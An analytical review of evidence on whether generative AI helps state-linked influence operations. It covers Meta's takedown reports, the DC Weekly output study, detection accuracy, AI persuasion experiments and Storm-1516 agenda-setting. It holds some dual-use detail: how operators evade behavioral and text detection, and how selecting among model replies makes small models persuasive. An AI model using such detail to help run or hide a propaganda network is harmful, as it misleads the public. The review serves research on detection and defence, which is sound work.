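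Meta's forecast did change. In 2024 it said existing defenses "appear effective at this time". In an August 2026 report, it wrote that defenders' advantage was "real, but likely not indefinite". In the same report's opening summary, Meta is more optimistic and promises a "durable advantage" to defenders who share what they find.

Meta's main concern was agentic AI, systems that plan a task, carry out its steps and adjust to the results on their own. It had not yet seen operators use such systems extensively. Agents would threaten Meta's defenses in a way that better writing does not. Operators had already used Claude to decide when some fake accounts should comment, and an agent could also decide whom each account befriends and how it reacts when Meta removes accounts connected to it.

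## What independent studies say about AI uplift

From the networks it has removed, Meta judges that AI has done little to help influence operations succeed. The main objection is that this sample includes only the operations Meta caught. If AI helped other networks stay hidden, the sample would understate how useful AI is.

### What removed networks can show

Outside researchers can't easily correct for this, because they often depend on platforms to tell them which accounts were fake. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (2026), a study of how such accounts behave, has the same limitation because all its comparisons "concern detected and removed campaigns". Its sample also shrank after removal, as the researchers could recover 146 of the 944 listed Reddit accounts and use 96.

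Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) covers GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose AI influence work became public through leaked documents rather than a platform takedown.

Meta is also judging its own defenses, and outsiders have fewer chances to check such judgements than they once did. Renée DiResta used to analyze takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 studies of takedowns and other influence operations between 2019 and 2024. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) recalls that platforms often gave researchers data on the accounts they had removed. The researchers' findings sometimes supported the platform's description of an operation, but not always. Meta still publishes technical indicators that help others find related activity, but not the engagement data that would settle the dispute over follower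 counts.

One of the Stanford analyses supports Meta's general picture. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Twitter released data on six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 84% got no likes. Low engagement was already normal by then for the networks that platforms caught, so finding it again in 2025 reveals little about AI.

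Meta didn't mention AI-written comments in May 2025, but this is weak evidence that there were none. In August 2026, it described four networks without mentioning AI, though it said elsewhere that they had used it.

Meta responds to the selection objection by saying that its detection doesn't depend on content. In August 2026 it wrote that it looks for behavioral and technical signals that should expose operators "regardless of how convincing their AI-generated content has become". The same report describes an example from outside influence operations, in which Meta acted against about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably for later use. Because these accounts hardly posted, there was little text to detect them by.

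This is a reasonable argument about concealment, since better text shouldn't help an account evade detection that doesn't use the text. But it doesn't cover AI that controls how accounts behave, and it can't show how many networks the behavioral signals miss. It also doesn't address output or persuasion, because detection that doesn't use an operation's posts can't measure how much of them AI wrote or whether anyone believed them.

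The networks Meta misses may not be very successful, though. Tech Policy Press' *old meets new in online influence* points out that the steps operators take to avoid getting caught can also limit their reach. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, an Iranian operation that began targeting English speakers in the summer of 2025 and lasted until the fourth quarter was too short-lived to build an authentic audience. An operation that lasted for years would have a better chance of building one.

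### Output

The best evidence on output comes from DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet with made-up journalists. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analyzed 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023, comparing those from before and after it adopted AI. They downloaded nearly all the site's posts before the BBC exposed it in December 2023, so the operators were presumably still working as usual.

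Until 20 September 2023, DC Weekly copied articles from other sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit and RT, with small edits. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the wording stopped matching the originals and the site accidentally published some of the model's notes. One note listed GPT-3 as the article's author, and another described the article's tone as cynical about the US government and NATO.

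After adopting AI, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the slowdown as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the gain.

This is a surprisingly large increase for operators who had previously just copied and pasted, since faster writing can't explain much of it. AI may also have helped to choose the articles, which could explain part of the increase. The published notes include scores for how important a source article was, with reasons. Wack and colleagues couldn't rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time.

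The range of topics grew as well. The researchers used a statistical model that treats each article as a mixture of 28 topics, and calculated the entropy of each mixture:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article on topic i. Entropy is zero when an article has only one topic and rises as the mix becomes more even. The average went from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it. This measures how many topics each article combined, not how many the whole site covered. But the site also drew on more varied sources and, according to a separate classifier, published more about guns, crime and international news in October than in June. The increase in coverage of guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

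Wack and colleagues then tested whether the articles had become less persuasive or credible. They chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed each of 880 American adults articles from only one period. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI therefore let the operators publish far more without measurably changing how persuasive the articles were. The study doesn't show how many people read the additional articles.

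In *Cheap Tricks*, a report by the research company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) likewise found that AI had made influence campaigns faster and larger. They call the material "AI slop" in the subtitle, although researchers had expected AI to make campaigns more sophisticated too.

Lower costs can also attract new operators, an effect that a study of one website can't detect. C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, told Axios that generative AI had made it possible for "a lot more firms" to sell these services.

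### Concealment

An operation may want to hide from readers, the platform, or both. Readers are not good at spotting AI text. In an experiment in *When Detection Fails* (2025), people judging whether a person or an AI wrote a tweet were right about 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Software is better than people at recognizing AI-written text. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models write replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. A classifier trained on equal numbers of human and AI replies was right 70–80% of the time, even after the researchers had tried to make the AI replies more human. Emotional tone was one of the most reliable clues. However, eight of the nine models were small, and all are now well behind the best available, so current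 models might be harder to recognize.

An accuracy of 80% is also much less useful on a real platform, where most comments come from people. If AI wrote 100 of 10,000 comments and the classifier correctly labeled 80% of each kind, it would flag 80 AI comments and 1,980 human ones. About 96% of the flagged comments would then be human. This is a good reason for Meta to look at behavior instead of prose. Platforms can also use both. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a method that combines text-detection scores from all of an account's tweets with evidence of how the account behaves.

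None of these studies can adequately test Meta's claim that AI hasn't helped networks evade its detection. To test it, researchers would need to compare how long fake accounts that use AI and fake accounts that don't survive on a platform, including accounts the platform didn't find itself.

Groups of AI agents that coordinate and adapt would be harder to detect from their behavior. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms of this kind are running influence operations at scale, although the technology they would need is advancing rapidly. This agrees with what Meta wrote in August 2026 and has the same weakness, because a swarm that hid well would leave little evidence.

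### Effect on an audience

More recently, DiResta wrote in the online publication Lawfare that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether the campaigns influence public opinion (*Production, Persuasion, and Power*, October 2026). One of her examples is Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. Using AI for planning could improve an operation without leaving any AI-written text for a platform to find.

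Making an influence operation more convincing doesn't guarantee it an audience. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to build a credible-looking research institute, much like the Burke Institute in Meta's August report. The institute listed real experts without their consent, but its posts reached few people.

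AI can change people's minds when they pay attention to it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average. The AI moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

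Most influence networks post short texts rather than hold conversations, so the results for written messages are more relevant to them. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive than one by GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the messages alone moved opinion by about seven points.

Operators wouldn't need an expensive model to get such effects. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o by adding a second model that picked the most persuasive of several replies. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common worry about AI propaganda, added less than one point.

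But these numbers don't measure AI uplift, because the control group had no persuasive conversation. To measure uplift, the researchers would have needed to compare the AI with human propagandists doing the same job. Wack and colleagues came closer to that comparison and found no gain in persuasiveness.

Persuading people in a survey is also different from reaching them on a platform. The participants were paid, and the researchers made sure they saw the argument. On X or Facebook, an operation first has to get someone to stop scrolling, and Storm-2035's typical tweet didn't get a single reply. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would keep up long political discussions with AI outside a survey. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) has the same limitation. In that study, people who talked to an AI about a petition were 12.8 percentage points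 more likely to sign it than people who had a neutral conversation. The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so even a real change of opinion may not lead to action.

The operators may not be trying to persuade people, though. *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) examined Storm-1516, the Russian campaign that DC Weekly belonged to. Between July 2023 and December 2024, the campaign spread 11 false stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's President Zelenskyy and his wife, including yachts and a Bugatti. Among posts on X that mentioned the couple, the share that included a keyword from one of the stories was close to zero before the story appeared, averaged 7.5% in the first week and fell to about 1% in the second.

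Some of those posts may have been disputing the story, so the researchers had a language model classify a sample of 40,000 posts. Posts accusing Zelenskyy of corruption rose from about 10% to 17% of the total in the first week, while fact-checks made up less than 0.4% over the whole period. Google searches for the stories also rose, which suggests real people were paying attention. Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that the campaign aims to change what people talk about, not what they think. Politicians may then mistake a prominent topic for what their supporters believe.

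Meta's reports would largely miss a success of this kind, however good its detection, because its policy targets coordinated fake accounts. Viginum, the French government's agency for foreign digital interference, examined 77 Storm-1516 stories and found that they spread mostly through paid influencers. It found no widespread use of coordinated fake accounts.

It is unclear how much AI contributed. Wack and colleagues thought DC Weekly's rewritten articles served mainly to make the site look like a real news outlet, so that the invented stories would seem credible. Warren and colleagues didn't try to separate the effect of the rewritten articles from the effect of paying influencers.
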